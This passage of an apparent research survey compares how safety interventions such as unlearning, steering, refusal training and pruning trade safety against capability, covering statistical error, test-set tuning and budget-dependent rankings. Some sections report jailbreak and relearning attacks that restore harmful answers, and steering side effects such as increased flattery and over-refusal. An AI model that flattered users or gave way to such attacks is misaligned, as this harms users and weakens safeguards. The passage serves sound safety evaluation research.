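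These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Ten sampled answers to each of 500 questions provide less information than one answer to each of 5,000 questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, standard errors that account for such repetition can be more than three times the usual ones. Averaging the ten answers to each question, then computing the error over the 500 averages, solves the problem. For questions that share a passage or a language, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a correction that adds the covariance within each group.

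*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Miller (2024) for the advice to report error bars and compare models question by question, and Messing (2026) for the finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. If the 0.19 above were too small by that much, the true figure would be between 0.3 and 0.5 points.

### Choosing settings on the test that reports the cost

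Suppose 30 settings of a method each lower accuracy by 2 points, and researchers measure each one on 500 questions with a standard error of 1 point. If the errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one setting appears to lose less than 1 point. The researchers would then publish that setting as meeting a 1-point limit, though it actually lowers accuracy by 2 points. Similar settings tend to have similar errors, so the chance of this is usually lower in practice. Saved checkpoints count as settings too, so trying four learning rates with eight checkpoints each means testing 32 settings.

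Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and text models to measure this bias. For each model and task, they tried 30 settings and chose the best using either separate validation data or the test set. Choosing on the test set raised average reported accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points. When they chose this way for every model, the rankings barely changed, and only 2 of the 40 combinations of model and task moved ahead of a rival. When they chose this way for only one model at a time, 18 did.

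So the bias does the most harm when it benefits only one method. A comparison at a fixed budget is also more vulnerable to this bias than a ranking by accuracy, because the biased estimate of capability loss determines which settings are allowed. A setting that is wrongly allowed may be stronger than the budget permits, and so may have a larger safety gain.

The remedy is to choose settings on one set of questions and report the capability cost on another. *Revisiting the Past* (2025), an unlearning study, used 15% of its evaluation data to choose settings and 85% to report results. On MMLU, the same split would leave about 11,900 questions for reporting, with a paired standard error of 0.20 points, compared with 0.19 for the full set. The other 2,100 questions would give an error of about 0.5 points when choosing settings, so an even split may be better when the permitted capability cost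 is small.

Scores on the data used for selection are too optimistic to report. In *When to Call an LLM* (2026), a study of emotion recognition, a 20-trial search on one dataset appeared to improve the score by 3.4 points on the selection data, but the improvement on fresh data was 0.35 points.

Chew and colleagues chose settings on the same examples they had used for unlearning, because they had only five training images per concept and considered that too few to split further. They reported results on new examples, so the test data did not influence the choice of settings. However, this method can favour settings that make the model forget particular photographs without forgetting the person or place in them.

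Detecting damage that the cost measure misses requires a different measure, because new questions of the same kind can't reveal it. Sondej and colleagues limited KL and also checked MMLU, where their own method stayed within 1–2% of the original model. *SteeringSafety* (2025) discards steering settings with a KL above 0.1 and chooses among the rest using validation data.

The choice of measure can also change which method ranks first. *Learning What to Forget* tuned its methods on the gap in extraction strength between retained and forgotten answers, then ranked them by a judge's scores. On the largest TOFU forget set with the larger model, RMU had the bigger gap (0.956 against 0.940), but the paper's own method had the higher judge score.

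### Showing that a cost is within the budget

If researchers strengthen a method until its measured cost equals the budget, its true cost is about as likely to be above the limit as below it. A non-inferiority test requires stronger evidence. It asks whether the upper confidence bound on the cost is inside the budget:

measured drop + 1.645 × standard error < budget.

The factor 1.645 means that a method whose true cost equals the budget would pass only 5% of the time. With a 1-point budget, a 70% starting score and 5% of answers changing correctness, the largest drops that pass are:

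| Questions | Analysis | Standard error | Largest measured drop that passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14,042 | Independent | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 14,042 | Paired | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 500 | Independent | 2.9 | None (needs a gain of 3.8) |
| 500 | Paired | 1.0 | None (needs a gain of 0.65) |

Papers more often report "no significant drop", which is a much weaker claim than passing a non-inferiority test. With 500 questions and paired answers, a measured drop of 1.5 points isn't significant at the usual 5% level, but it is still over the budget, and the upper bound on the true drop is about 3.1 points. Researchers could also make a finding of "no significant drop" more likely by asking fewer questions, whereas asking fewer questions makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass.

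The two criteria can also disagree in the other direction. On all of MMLU, a paired drop of 0.5 points is statistically significant, but its upper bound is 0.81 points, so the method passes, and a developer who has decided to accept a 1-point loss has no reason to reject it.

If a method truly lowers a model's score by half a point, a non-inferiority test needs about 12,400 paired questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the drop is below 1 point. MMLU is large enough, but most tests of written reasoning or agent tasks aren't. On those, researchers need to either allow a larger drop or state that the test can't show whether the method stays within the limit. They should still set the limit before the test, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does.

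### Training seeds and judge runs

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models with different capability costs. Fregonara and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.2–0.3 points between runs on a standard image task and 0.8–2.7 points on three language tasks. They also varied the data splits and settings between runs, so seeds alone would probably cause less variation.

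Asking more questions doesn't reduce this variation. Suppose the capability cost has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds. With one run, the combined standard error on MMLU is √(0.19² + 0.5²) = 0.53 points, almost three times the error from the questions alone. Averaging five runs reduces it to about 0.29 points.

A developer who has already trained the model it will release only needs to know that model's capability cost, but researchers who claim that one method is better than another need several runs of each, with different seeds. Lee and colleagues averaged three training runs in the experiment on their smallest model, while *Learning What to Forget* evaluated one final run per method. Shkabrii and colleagues used the same seed for every method within a benchmark, which makes the experiments easier to repeat. But a seed that happens to suit one method may not suit another,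 so sharing it doesn't remove the noise. Reporting only the best of several seeds would be another way of using test results to choose a model.

Steering and pruning may involve no training, but their results also vary with the prompts used to compute the vector or rank the weights. Researchers can measure this variation by repeating the computation with a different sample of prompts.

A model's answers to the same question can also vary. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers to the same questions reduces only the prediction noise. When prediction noise is the larger of the two, averaging answers and pairing results by question can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable.

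Judges also add variation. *Learning What to Forget* reports that its judge, GPT-5.4 mini, could return different results for the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. The researchers judged each answer only once because a full evaluation pass cost about $180 in judge fees. When they repeated some judgements, the changes were small compared with the differences between methods. Repeating judgements reduces only the random part of a judge's error, but the researchers also compared the judge with people and found that they agreed on about 96% of 440 answers.

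Researchers can check for several of these sources at once by evaluating the unmodified model twice, with new samples and new judge runs, and treating the second evaluation as if it were an intervention. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind. If the second score is often 0.8 points lower than the first, the evaluation is too noisy to enforce a 1-point budget.

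## How the choice of budget changes the ranking of unlearning methods

The ranking of unlearning methods can depend on the budget, even with perfect measurements and equal tuning. If two methods' trade-off curves cross, loosening the limit on the same cost measure can change which method ranks higher. Switching to another cost measure can also change the ranking, because the new limit may allow one method to be applied more strongly but require another to be applied more weakly.

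### When two cost measures give the same ranking

Let C be the cost of a setting in one measure and D its cost in another. Suppose that

D = φ(C)

for every setting of every method, where φ is a single increasing function. A setting then has C ≤ b exactly when it has D ≤ φ(b). The two budgets allow the same settings, so each method has the same best gain under both, and the rankings agree.

The same function links loss and perplexity on the same text for every method, because perplexity is e raised to the loss. For a single model, this is also true of MMLU points lost and the share of its above-chance accuracy lost. The function linking KL divergence to MMLU accuracy may differ between methods.

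In an invented example, method A blocks 60% of harmful requests at a KL of 0.03 and loses 3 MMLU points, while method B blocks 70% at the same KL and loses 9 points. B leads under a KL limit of 0.03. Under a limit of 3 MMLU points, A can keep its setting, but B has to be applied more weakly. If B's MMLU loss is proportional to its KL, it reaches the limit at a KL of 0.01, where by the square-root rule it blocks 70/√3, or about 40%, of harmful requests, which puts A ahead by about 20 points.

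An unlearning method with a large enough lead stays ahead even if capability cost is measured differently. To check, one can compare the leader's gain at the smallest budget it might have under the new measure to the rival's gain at the largest budget it might have. If the leader still has the larger gain, the ranking doesn't depend on exactly how budgets convert between the measures.

### A competition in which the limit decided the winner

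*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams submitted unlearning code and the organisers ran it on private data. The models had memorised invented stories, invented biographies with details like phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. The final score was the average of three numbers: a score for forgetting the right documents and keeping the rest, a score for resisting membership inference (an attack that tries to tell whether a text was in the training data), and MMLU accuracy. Entries for the larger, 7-billion-parameter model also had to keep an MMLU accuracy of at least 37.1%, which is 75% of the original 49.4%.

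This limit decided first place. A team called SHA256 had a final score of 0.711, but its model's MMLU accuracy was 27.5%, so the organisers disqualified it. AILS-NTUA won with 0.706. The published scores also show which team would have led under stricter limits:

| Minimum MMLU, as a share of the original | Leading team among those with published scores | Final score | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
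| None | SHA256 | 0.711 | 27.5% |
| 75% | AILS-NTUA | 0.706 | 44.3% |
| 90% | ZJUKLAB | 0.487 | 47.1% |
| 96% | Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.376 | 48.5% |

AILS-NTUA misses the 90% limit by less than 0.2 points, about the size of a chance error on MMLU. The official limit was loose enough that a model could lose half of its ability, after correcting for guessing, and still qualify.

The table doesn't reliably show which team would have won under other rules, because the teams knew the limit. MMLU scores formed two clusters, one above the limit and one below, with most entries above. Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that teams deliberately stopped unlearning before their scores fell below it. With a 90% limit, AILS-NTUA would probably have unlearned a little less and might still have won.

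SHA256 might also have qualified at a weaker setting. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the team's own account, attributes part of the damage to overfitting, since the organisers' dataset was about twice the size of the public one. It also suggests that larger models need fewer update steps.

### Eight methods, with and without privacy

Dorna and colleagues used OpenUnlearning to compare eight methods on TOFU. The task was to make a 1-billion-parameter Llama model forget 10% of the invented authors. They gave each method 27 tuning trials, although the grids they list contain 20 to 27 settings. For each method, they kept the checkpoint with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and utility.

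The forgetting score combines four measures of how much knowledge the model retains. The utility score combines TOFU's own utility measure with the fluency of answers about forgotten topics, relative to the original model. The privacy score uses four membership inference attacks and is high when the unlearned model behaves like one that was never trained on the forget set. The AltPO method trains the model to give plausible but false answers. IdkNLL and IdkDPO train it to say "I don't know", with IdkDPO using preference training.

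| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall, with privacy | Overall, without privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
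| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO ranks first and gradient difference last when the measure of success includes privacy. When privacy is excluded, gradient difference ranks first and SimNPO sixth. Both rankings use the same models and utility scores, so the reversal comes from the change in how success is measured, not from the capability budget.

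The ranking without privacy would put the ideal result of unlearning, a model retrained without the forget set, behind six of the eight methods. The retrained model has a forgetting score of 0.31 and a utility of 0.99, which give a harmonic mean of 0.47. Gradient difference gets its high score by making the right answers far less likely than they are for a model that was never trained on them.

Dorna and colleagues didn't rank the methods under different utility limits, but their scores make it possible to do so. Among the methods that meet each minimum, these forget most:

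| Minimum utility | First | Second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | Gradient difference (0.97) | AltPO (0.63) |
| 0.90 | AltPO (0.63) | IdkDPO (0.56) |
| 0.98 | NPO (0.52) | SimNPO (0.32) |

The budget changes the ranking here. RMU, which ranked second when the overall score included privacy, doesn't rank first at any minimum utility, because gradient difference both forgets more and keeps more utility. If the gain is measured by privacy instead of forgetting, SimNPO ranks first at every minimum, because it scores highest on both privacy and utility.

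These leaders are provisional, since each method has a single checkpoint and nobody tuned it for these minimums. Suppose one run of gradient difference had reached 0.75 on forgetting and 0.95 on utility. It would beat AltPO at a minimum utility of 0.90, but its harmonic mean is 0.84, so the selection rule would have discarded it for the published checkpoint, which has 0.87. Dorna and colleagues have released their checkpoints, so other researchers could draw a curve for each method and see which of these changes in ranking remain.

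### RepSelect under KL budgets from 0.003 to 0.3

Sondej and colleagues measured how the ranking of unlearning methods changes with the budget. Their method, RepSelect, is based on an explanation of why forgotten knowledge returns so easily. In Llama-3.1-8B, they took the 50 directions along which activations on hazardous biology text vary most. These directions also carried 36% of the variation on harmless biology text, so changing them damages ordinary abilities. Relearning also acts on these 50 directions, which accounted for 34% of the weight change from a simulated attacker's fine-tuning, among the directions analysed, and 33–41% of the change from rival unlearning methods.

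RepSelect mostly avoids the 50 directions, which held only about 6% of its update. It adds up the weight gradients over the forget set, finds the 512 strongest directions in the total, and shrinks each in proportion to its strength, so a direction ten times as strong as the weakest of the 512 shrinks to a tenth of its size. It then applies what remains as one update.

The main experiments compared RepSelect with five other methods on three models and five forget sets, two of which targeted behaviours (approval of animal abuse, and flattery) instead of knowledge. Training stopped at a WikiText KL of 0.01. In all 15 combinations of model and forget set, RepSelect reduced the probability of the unwanted answers after relearning more than any other method. Its reduction was 4 to 40 times that of the next best method, with a median of 10.

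On Llama with WMDP's biology questions, for example, the answer probability after relearning was 16.8% for the original model, 14.8% for NPO and 3.8% for RepSelect, so RepSelect's reduction was 6.5 times NPO's. When the models had to write their answers, the original model produced 28.3% of the reference answer's words, compared with 25.2% for NPO and 16.9% for RepSelect, so RepSelect's reduction was only 3.7 times NPO's.

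Sondej and colleagues then repeated this comparison on the same model and questions with KL budgets from 0.003 to 0.3. They let each method run for up to 100 passes over the data so that all would reach the budget. RepSelect's answer probability after relearning fell from 7.7% at the tightest budget to 0.5% at the loosest, while every other method stayed above 11% at every budget.

RepSelect at a KL of 0.003 beat every rival method at 0.3, a budget a hundred times as large. A lead this large can survive a change in the measure of capability loss, and the choice of measure did matter here because equal KL didn't mean equal MMLU loss. At a KL of 0.3, RepSelect's MMLU accuracy had fallen 22 points, from 71.3% to 49.4%. The rivals stayed between 68% and 72% at every budget, so none lost much more than 3 points.

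This may be because the rival methods change common directions, which affects how well the model predicts everyday words on WikiText more than how it answers exam questions. RepSelect changes rarer directions, which may matter little for an average Wikipedia sentence but a lot for a specialist question. Sondej and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

If a model may lose at most 3 MMLU points, it must score at least 68.3%. RepSelect scored between 68.7% and 70.4% at KL budgets up to 0.03, so those checkpoints qualify, with answer probabilities of at most about 7.7%. RepSelect still ranks first, but the limit excludes its best results, because it had already lost almost 10 points at a KL of 0.1.

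A tighter MMLU limit makes the result less certain. RepSelect's smallest loss in this experiment was 0.9 points, so it would barely pass a 1-point limit, and none of its tested checkpoints would pass a half-point limit. In a separate evaluation in the same paper, however, the original model scored 64.0% and RepSelect scored 63.8% at the standard KL budget, a loss of 0.2 points. The leading method under a half-point limit may therefore depend on how researchers run MMLU.

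The sweep also used settings tuned only for a KL of 0.01. Rival methods tuned for a KL of 0.3 might have done better at that budget, but the best of them would have to fall from above 11% to below 7.7% to beat even RepSelect's mildest checkpoint. RepSelect's inventors ran the sweep, and it covers only one model and 95 questions.

RepSelect's lead also depends partly on measuring after relearning. On Llama with the animal-abuse data, the other methods suppressed the behaviour about as well as RepSelect until relearning brought it back. A company that neither releases its weights nor offers fine-tuning might see little difference between the methods on that task.

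### One leader across a range of perplexity limits

GraphSU leads at every perplexity limit from 5 to 50 in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*. It is meant for facts that a model can reconstruct from other training examples. It links examples that share people, facts, wording or similar gradients, and applies weaker unlearning to the ones most closely linked to the forget set. Leakage is the share of test prompts for which the model's answer closely resembles the removed one.

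The study covers three kinds of deletion. For GPT-2 Medium on TOFU, the published scores give the full range of limits over which GraphSU leads:

| What the model had to forget | GraphSU leads for perplexity limits | Leader just below that range | Leader above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole answers | 3.27 to 79.1 | SELU | GRU |
| Everything about a person | 4.94 and up | GraphSU without its graph | None |
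| Part of an answer | 1.91 and up | SELU | None |

GraphSU's lead doesn't depend on the exact limit. On whole answers, a developer whose limit is just below 3.27 would have to choose SELU, which removes very little, and few developers would accept a limit high enough to allow GRU.

All of these limits are on perplexity, but GraphSU looks worse on F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers. In a separate experiment in the paper, the model before unlearning had a perplexity of 4.30 on retained text and an F1 score of 72.6%. If these figures are comparable with the main results, GraphSU improves perplexity to 3.27 but lowers F1 by 30 points, to 42.4%. A limit on F1 could exclude GraphSU even though it passes every perplexity limit in the published range.

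The range also means little for the larger model in the study, a Llama with 3 billion parameters. Every method had a perplexity below 2 on that model, so a limit of 5 excludes nothing. On whole answers, GraphSU leaked 13.3% at a perplexity of 1.96, and AltPO, the best of the rest, leaked 90.0% at 1.08. A limit between those two perplexities could change the ranking, because it would exclude GraphSU but not AltPO. As in the OpenUnlearning comparison, each method has only one operating point, and each result comes from one training seed.

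### Crossing curves and near-ties

Fan and colleagues varied the weight of the retain term for RMU and SimNPO and combined multiple-choice and written scores for both forgetting and utility. The two methods' trade-off curves appear to cross. RMU had the better trade-off where utility stayed high, while SimNPO came closer to complete forgetting but lost more utility. A developer should therefore prefer RMU under a strict utility limit and SimNPO when removal must be nearly complete. They fitted the curves to points from one 8-billion-parameter model, so where the curves cross is uncertain.

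They also show why a budget should apply to the version of the model that people will use. They removed knowledge of certain books with NPO and RMU, then compressed both models to 4 bits:

| Model | Knowledge of removed books | Related knowledge to be kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NPO, full precision | 2.1 | 55.3 |
| RMU, full precision | 24.4 | 59.6 |
| NPO, 4-bit | 30.3 | 48.8 |
| RMU, 4-bit | 8.2 | 25.8 |

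NPO produces far more forgetting than RMU at full precision, but far less after compression. Compression also removed more than half of the knowledge the RMU model was supposed to keep. If we require a minimum of 40 in the last column, RMU no longer qualifies after compression, so NPO still ranks higher even though compression reversed much of its forgetting.

Some unlearning methods are too close in performance to rank reliably at any budget. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods performed about equally well when utility had to stay above 0.8, and each was best in some settings. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that a method called DIR-R beat one called Projected Causal by 0.014, but a rerun with new training seeds put Projected Causal ahead by 0.86. If the two runs had also used different budgets, a reader could easily have attributed this chance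 reversal to the budget.

### Reporting how stable a ranking is

A ranking is likely to hold across budgets when the leader at a tight limit still beats its rivals at a loose one, as RepSelect did. It can easily change when the gains are close or when the methods damage different abilities. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, the added training step made forgetting more durable for all fourteen methods, but utility fell mainly in the gradient-difference family and some variants of NPO. A strict utility limit would penalise those methods for a step that others could take with little loss of utility.

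Rankings also change easily when they are based on models that few people would accept. Mixing weights back towards the original model put gradient ascent far behind NPO on one TOFU test. A minimum retain score of 75% would exclude every fully trained RULE model.

Researchers could report this stability as a rank correlation. They would rank the methods at several budgets and compute Spearman's coefficient for each pair of budgets. If there are n methods, no ties, and d is the difference between a method's two ranks, the coefficient is

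ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation between the orders of methods at two budgets is 1 if the orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tied methods share their average rank, and the coefficient is then the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. A method with no qualifying setting should count as having zero gain, because its users could always leave the model unchanged.

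The forgetting ranks of the eight OpenUnlearning methods at a minimum utility of 0.75 have a correlation of 0.44 with their ranks at 0.90. Most of the disagreement comes from gradient difference, which drops from first place to a tie for last. Without it, the correlation is 0.94. Between the ranks at 0.75 and 0.98, the correlation for all eight methods is only 0.02, largely because six of them no longer qualify at 0.98.

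*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) offers a precedent for testing whether a ranking holds. It ranks sets of languages in which to carry out unlearning and compares the order across two separate forget requests. The correlations were about 0.90 to 0.95 on most comparisons and 0.67 at the lowest.

 In the lowest case, the two orders had only one of their top five sets in common.

The same study measures how much the ranking changes when only the order of the training data changes. The typical correlations were between 0.76 and 0.84. Unlearning comparisons need a similar baseline, which researchers can get by ranking the methods twice at one budget with different seeds. If the correlation is 0.8 both between two budgets and between two seeds, there is no evidence that the budget affects the ranking.

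The correlation can be high even when the best method changes. If the first and second of eight methods swap places and the rest keep their ranks, ρ is 0.98, although a developer would choose a different method. Researchers should therefore also state which method leads over each range of budgets, and by how much, for each cost measure they used.

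## Steering, unlearning, refusal training and pruning compared with one another

Developers can choose among steering, unlearning, refusal training and pruning, but most published rankings of safety interventions compare methods within a single family. Studies that compare different families rarely do so at equal capability cost, and none of the studies below does so for all four.

### Repairing a model that has lost its refusals

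Fine-tuning a model on harmless data, such as mathematics problems or legal texts, can weaken its refusals. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for comparing ways to restore them. Weight patching adds the weight change from a separate round of safety training to the fine-tuned model. Constrained fine-tuning repeats the fine-tuning with a safeguard that protects the refusals. Both methods are closely related to refusal training. The library also covers unlearning and steering, but it has no separate category for pruning.

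The safety score is the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests. These are the results for two Llama models:

| Model and fine-tuning data | No repair | Weight patching | Constrained fine-tuning | Unlearning (NPO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, mathematics | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| 8B, legal | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| 8B, code | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
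| 3B, code | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The leading family of methods changes from row to row, and nobody compared them at equal capability loss. NPO leads on both code models, but Seth and colleagues have complete capability measurements only for the mathematics and legal models. The score is the share of requests refused, so a model that refuses everything would score 100%. The 3B model refused 78.1% of the requests before any fine-tuning, so its 99.1% after NPO could include a lot of over-refusal. The library measures over-refusal separately, but the comparison sets no limit on it.

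Where capability figures exist, they vary widely. The 8B model scored 8.9 points higher on mathematics word problems after constrained fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning. SCRUB reduced the model's score on those problems to zero. But SCRUB was one of the two best methods when Chew and colleagues tuned nine unlearning methods separately, so a result from a single setting is weak evidence of how well it can perform.

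Seth and colleagues leave steering out of this table because it produces no repaired weights and "answers a different deployment question". They do combine it with a weight patch in a case study of a credit-risk assistant. Strong steering of the late layers badly damaged the assistant's work. Gentler steering of early layers raised refusals of harmful requests from 93.5% to 97.5% and left the quality of its loan decisions about the same. Refusals of requests for unfair lending rose from 4.2% to 8.3%, which would be an increase from one refusal to two if the test had 24 prompts.

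### Weight edits and steering at equal accuracy

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, compared methods at equal cost, measured as mean accuracy on three tests of mathematics, programming and common sense. Their method turns a steering vector into a permanent change to the weights. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token. The edit instead changes the output of one component, such as an attention head or a single neuron, by

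λ · (k·h) · v,

where h is the component's input, v is the steering vector scaled to length one, and k is the input direction to which the component already responds by writing along v. The edit therefore does a lot on inputs that already activate the behaviour and little on the rest, much like a gate.

The strength λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output:

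λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)).

With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, a component with g = 0.3 gets λ = 0.5, while one with g = 0.05 is not edited. For safety, most of the edits were to a few attention heads. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that pruning a tiny share of weights is enough to suppress harmful answers.

Sun and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models under two kinds of jailbreak. At equal accuracy, the edits beat the best steering method by 17.2% on refusals. On Mistral, one of the two models, a steering method called contrastive activation addition did nearly as well as the edits.

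This is the best-controlled comparison between methods that change activations and methods that change weights. However, safety here means refusing, and the accuracy budget is measured without harmless requests that sound dangerous, so over-refusal doesn't count against it. A separate experiment measured over-refusal. The weight edits also have three settings to tune, while a steering vector at a fixed layer has one. Still, the result suggests that much of the accuracy lost to steering comes from applying it everywhere, since both approaches start from the same kind of vector.

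### What refusal training costs a reasoning model

*Safety Tax* measured one refusal-trained reasoning model, s1.1-32B, at two very different operating points. Developers made the model by training an ordinary Qwen model further on worked reasoning. Accuracy is the average over three math and science tests, and the last column is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
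| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model trained on direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Direct refusals look like the safer dataset, and SafeChain looks like the cheaper one. The square-root rule suggests that they may be about equally good. Direct refusals cut harmful answers by 59.6 points for a loss of 30.9 points of accuracy. Scaled down to SafeChain's loss of 7.1 points, they would cut harmful answers by

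59.6 × √(7.1 / 30.9) ≈ 28.6 points,

compared with SafeChain's 29.6. A loss of 30.9 points is far outside the range of small changes, so this is only a guess. Anyone with the two sets of weights could check it by mixing them with the original.

The comparison should also include the ordinary Qwen model in the first row of the table. After training on direct refusals, the model reasoned worse than this ordinary model, which it came from. A developer willing to lose 31 points could instead use the ordinary model, which loses 23 but gives harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions, compared with 0.8% after refusal training. Which is better depends on the safety requirement.

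Capability loss also depends on the model. On a second reasoning model, SafeChain lowered accuracy on a science test by only 1 point. *Safety Tax* conjectures that SafeChain did little damage there because its examples came from a related model. On a third model, SafeChain worsened both measures, lowering accuracy by 8 points and slightly raising the share of harmful answers, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

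*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method meant to reduce this loss of capability. During safety training, the method freezes the weights most important for reasoning. Orgad and colleagues used a similar safeguard when pruning.

The results for steering in *Chain of Risk* and refusal training in SafeChain are hard to compare directly, because the studies used models of different sizes, different harmful requests and different capability tests. *Chain of Risk* cut a reasoning model's unsafe outputs by 40.8% and kept 97.7% of its accuracy, while SafeChain cut harmful answers by 49% and kept 89% of accuracy. The steered model was tested on three general benchmarks, and the refusal-trained model on competition mathematics, where long solutions are easily spoiled.

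### Rankings among training methods, and pruning's few rivals

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues plotted trade-off curves for methods of teaching a model something new without making it misbehave elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice, as a stand-in for a skill that is useful only in its own field. Each of the seven methods could use about 300 examples of good behaviour. Adding these examples to the training data didn't help. The best trade-offs came from a KL penalty on the examples and from a form of preference training.

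In a second experiment, a small Gemma model learned mathematics from data that also taught it to agree with users' mistakes. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each training step that would affect the good examples, had the best tradeoff. It has no strength setting, so it gave a single point rather than a curve, and the error bars were wide even with six training seeds. Both experiments measured skill the model failed to learn rather than skill it lost, so these curves help a developer choose a training method but don't show how training compares with the other families of intervention.

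Even fewer studies compare pruning directly with the other methods. Pochinkov and Schoots found their pruning method hard to compare with steering, and the other results come from unlearning studies. Chew and colleagues tested a pruning method that ranked near the middle in their experiments. *Distance Is Not Enough* reports that a method that removes weights resisted relearning better than RMU.

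### Side effects of steering

Researchers have studied steering's side effects more broadly than those of any other family of interventions. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a study from EleutherAI and Microsoft, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues looked for a feature that drives refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and held it at a fixed high value on every token. They compared this with attention steering, which makes the model attend more to a safety instruction in its prompt.

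| Intervention | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |

Raising the steering value from 10 to 12 raised the refusal rate by about 5 points and tripled the drop in MMLU score. The steered model never refused a benchmark question, so over-refusal can't explain the drop. It had started to favour answer C on MMLU. Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy did as much damage or more, so the damage seems to come from this steering method rather than from its use for safety. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern, losing 9 points on MMLU and 18 on GSM8K.

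The interventions in the second and fourth rows happen to be nearly matched, since both refuse about 91% of unsafe requests and their benchmark scores are within about 2 points of each other. Feature steering refuses fewer harmless requests than attention steering. Attacks that build up over several turns succeeded 43% of the time under feature steering, 68% under attention steering and 56% with no intervention. The safety instruction alone barely changed the benchmark scores and brought refusals to only 69.5%.

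*SteeringSafety* covers far more behaviours. It applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, targeting one behaviour at a time and measuring what else changed. The conference version reports that social behaviours, such as flattering the user or trying to prolong the conversation, got worse by up to 76%. Steering a model to answer harmful requests lowered its commonsense moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by between 21% to the right and 19% to the left, depending on the model. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average.

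The side-effect score is

√(average of (score after − score before)² over all tests outside the target).

Like KL, this score counts an improvement as a side effect. *SteeringSafety* ranks the methods by dividing the gain on the target by this score. For harmful requests, two methods that remove a direction instead of adding one had the best ratios. For bias, the LAT method had ratios of 7.1 and 8.7 on two models, although its gains were small. A ratio tends to favour weak interventions. If gain grows in proportion to strength and side effects grow with the square of strength, halving the strength doubles the ratio. Comparing gains under a limit on side effects would avoid this.

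These results seem to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who found large losses in reasoning. One likely reason is that *SteeringSafety* discards directions that change the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions, as measured by KL divergence. Without that filter, side effects often more than doubled, so the finding that steering spares reasoning applies to directions that passed it.

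### Damage that appears only under attack

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered in the opposite direction, to make models refuse fewer harmless requests. This can make models more useful but also less safe. Goyal and Daumé tested five methods on four models and checked for damage to general ability, refusal of plainly harmful requests, and refusal of the same requests with a jailbreak prompt in front.

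General ability mostly held up. The exception was a trained steering vector that lowered a Qwen model's MMLU accuracy by 29 points. Refusal of plain harmful requests fell by at most 10 points. Under jailbreaks, however, safety fell for every method on every model:

| Model | Safety under jailbreaks before steering | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | 55% | 19–30 |
| Qwen 7B | 60% | 5–18 |
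| Llama 3B | 92% | 8–15 |
| Gemma 2B | 60% | 10–16 |

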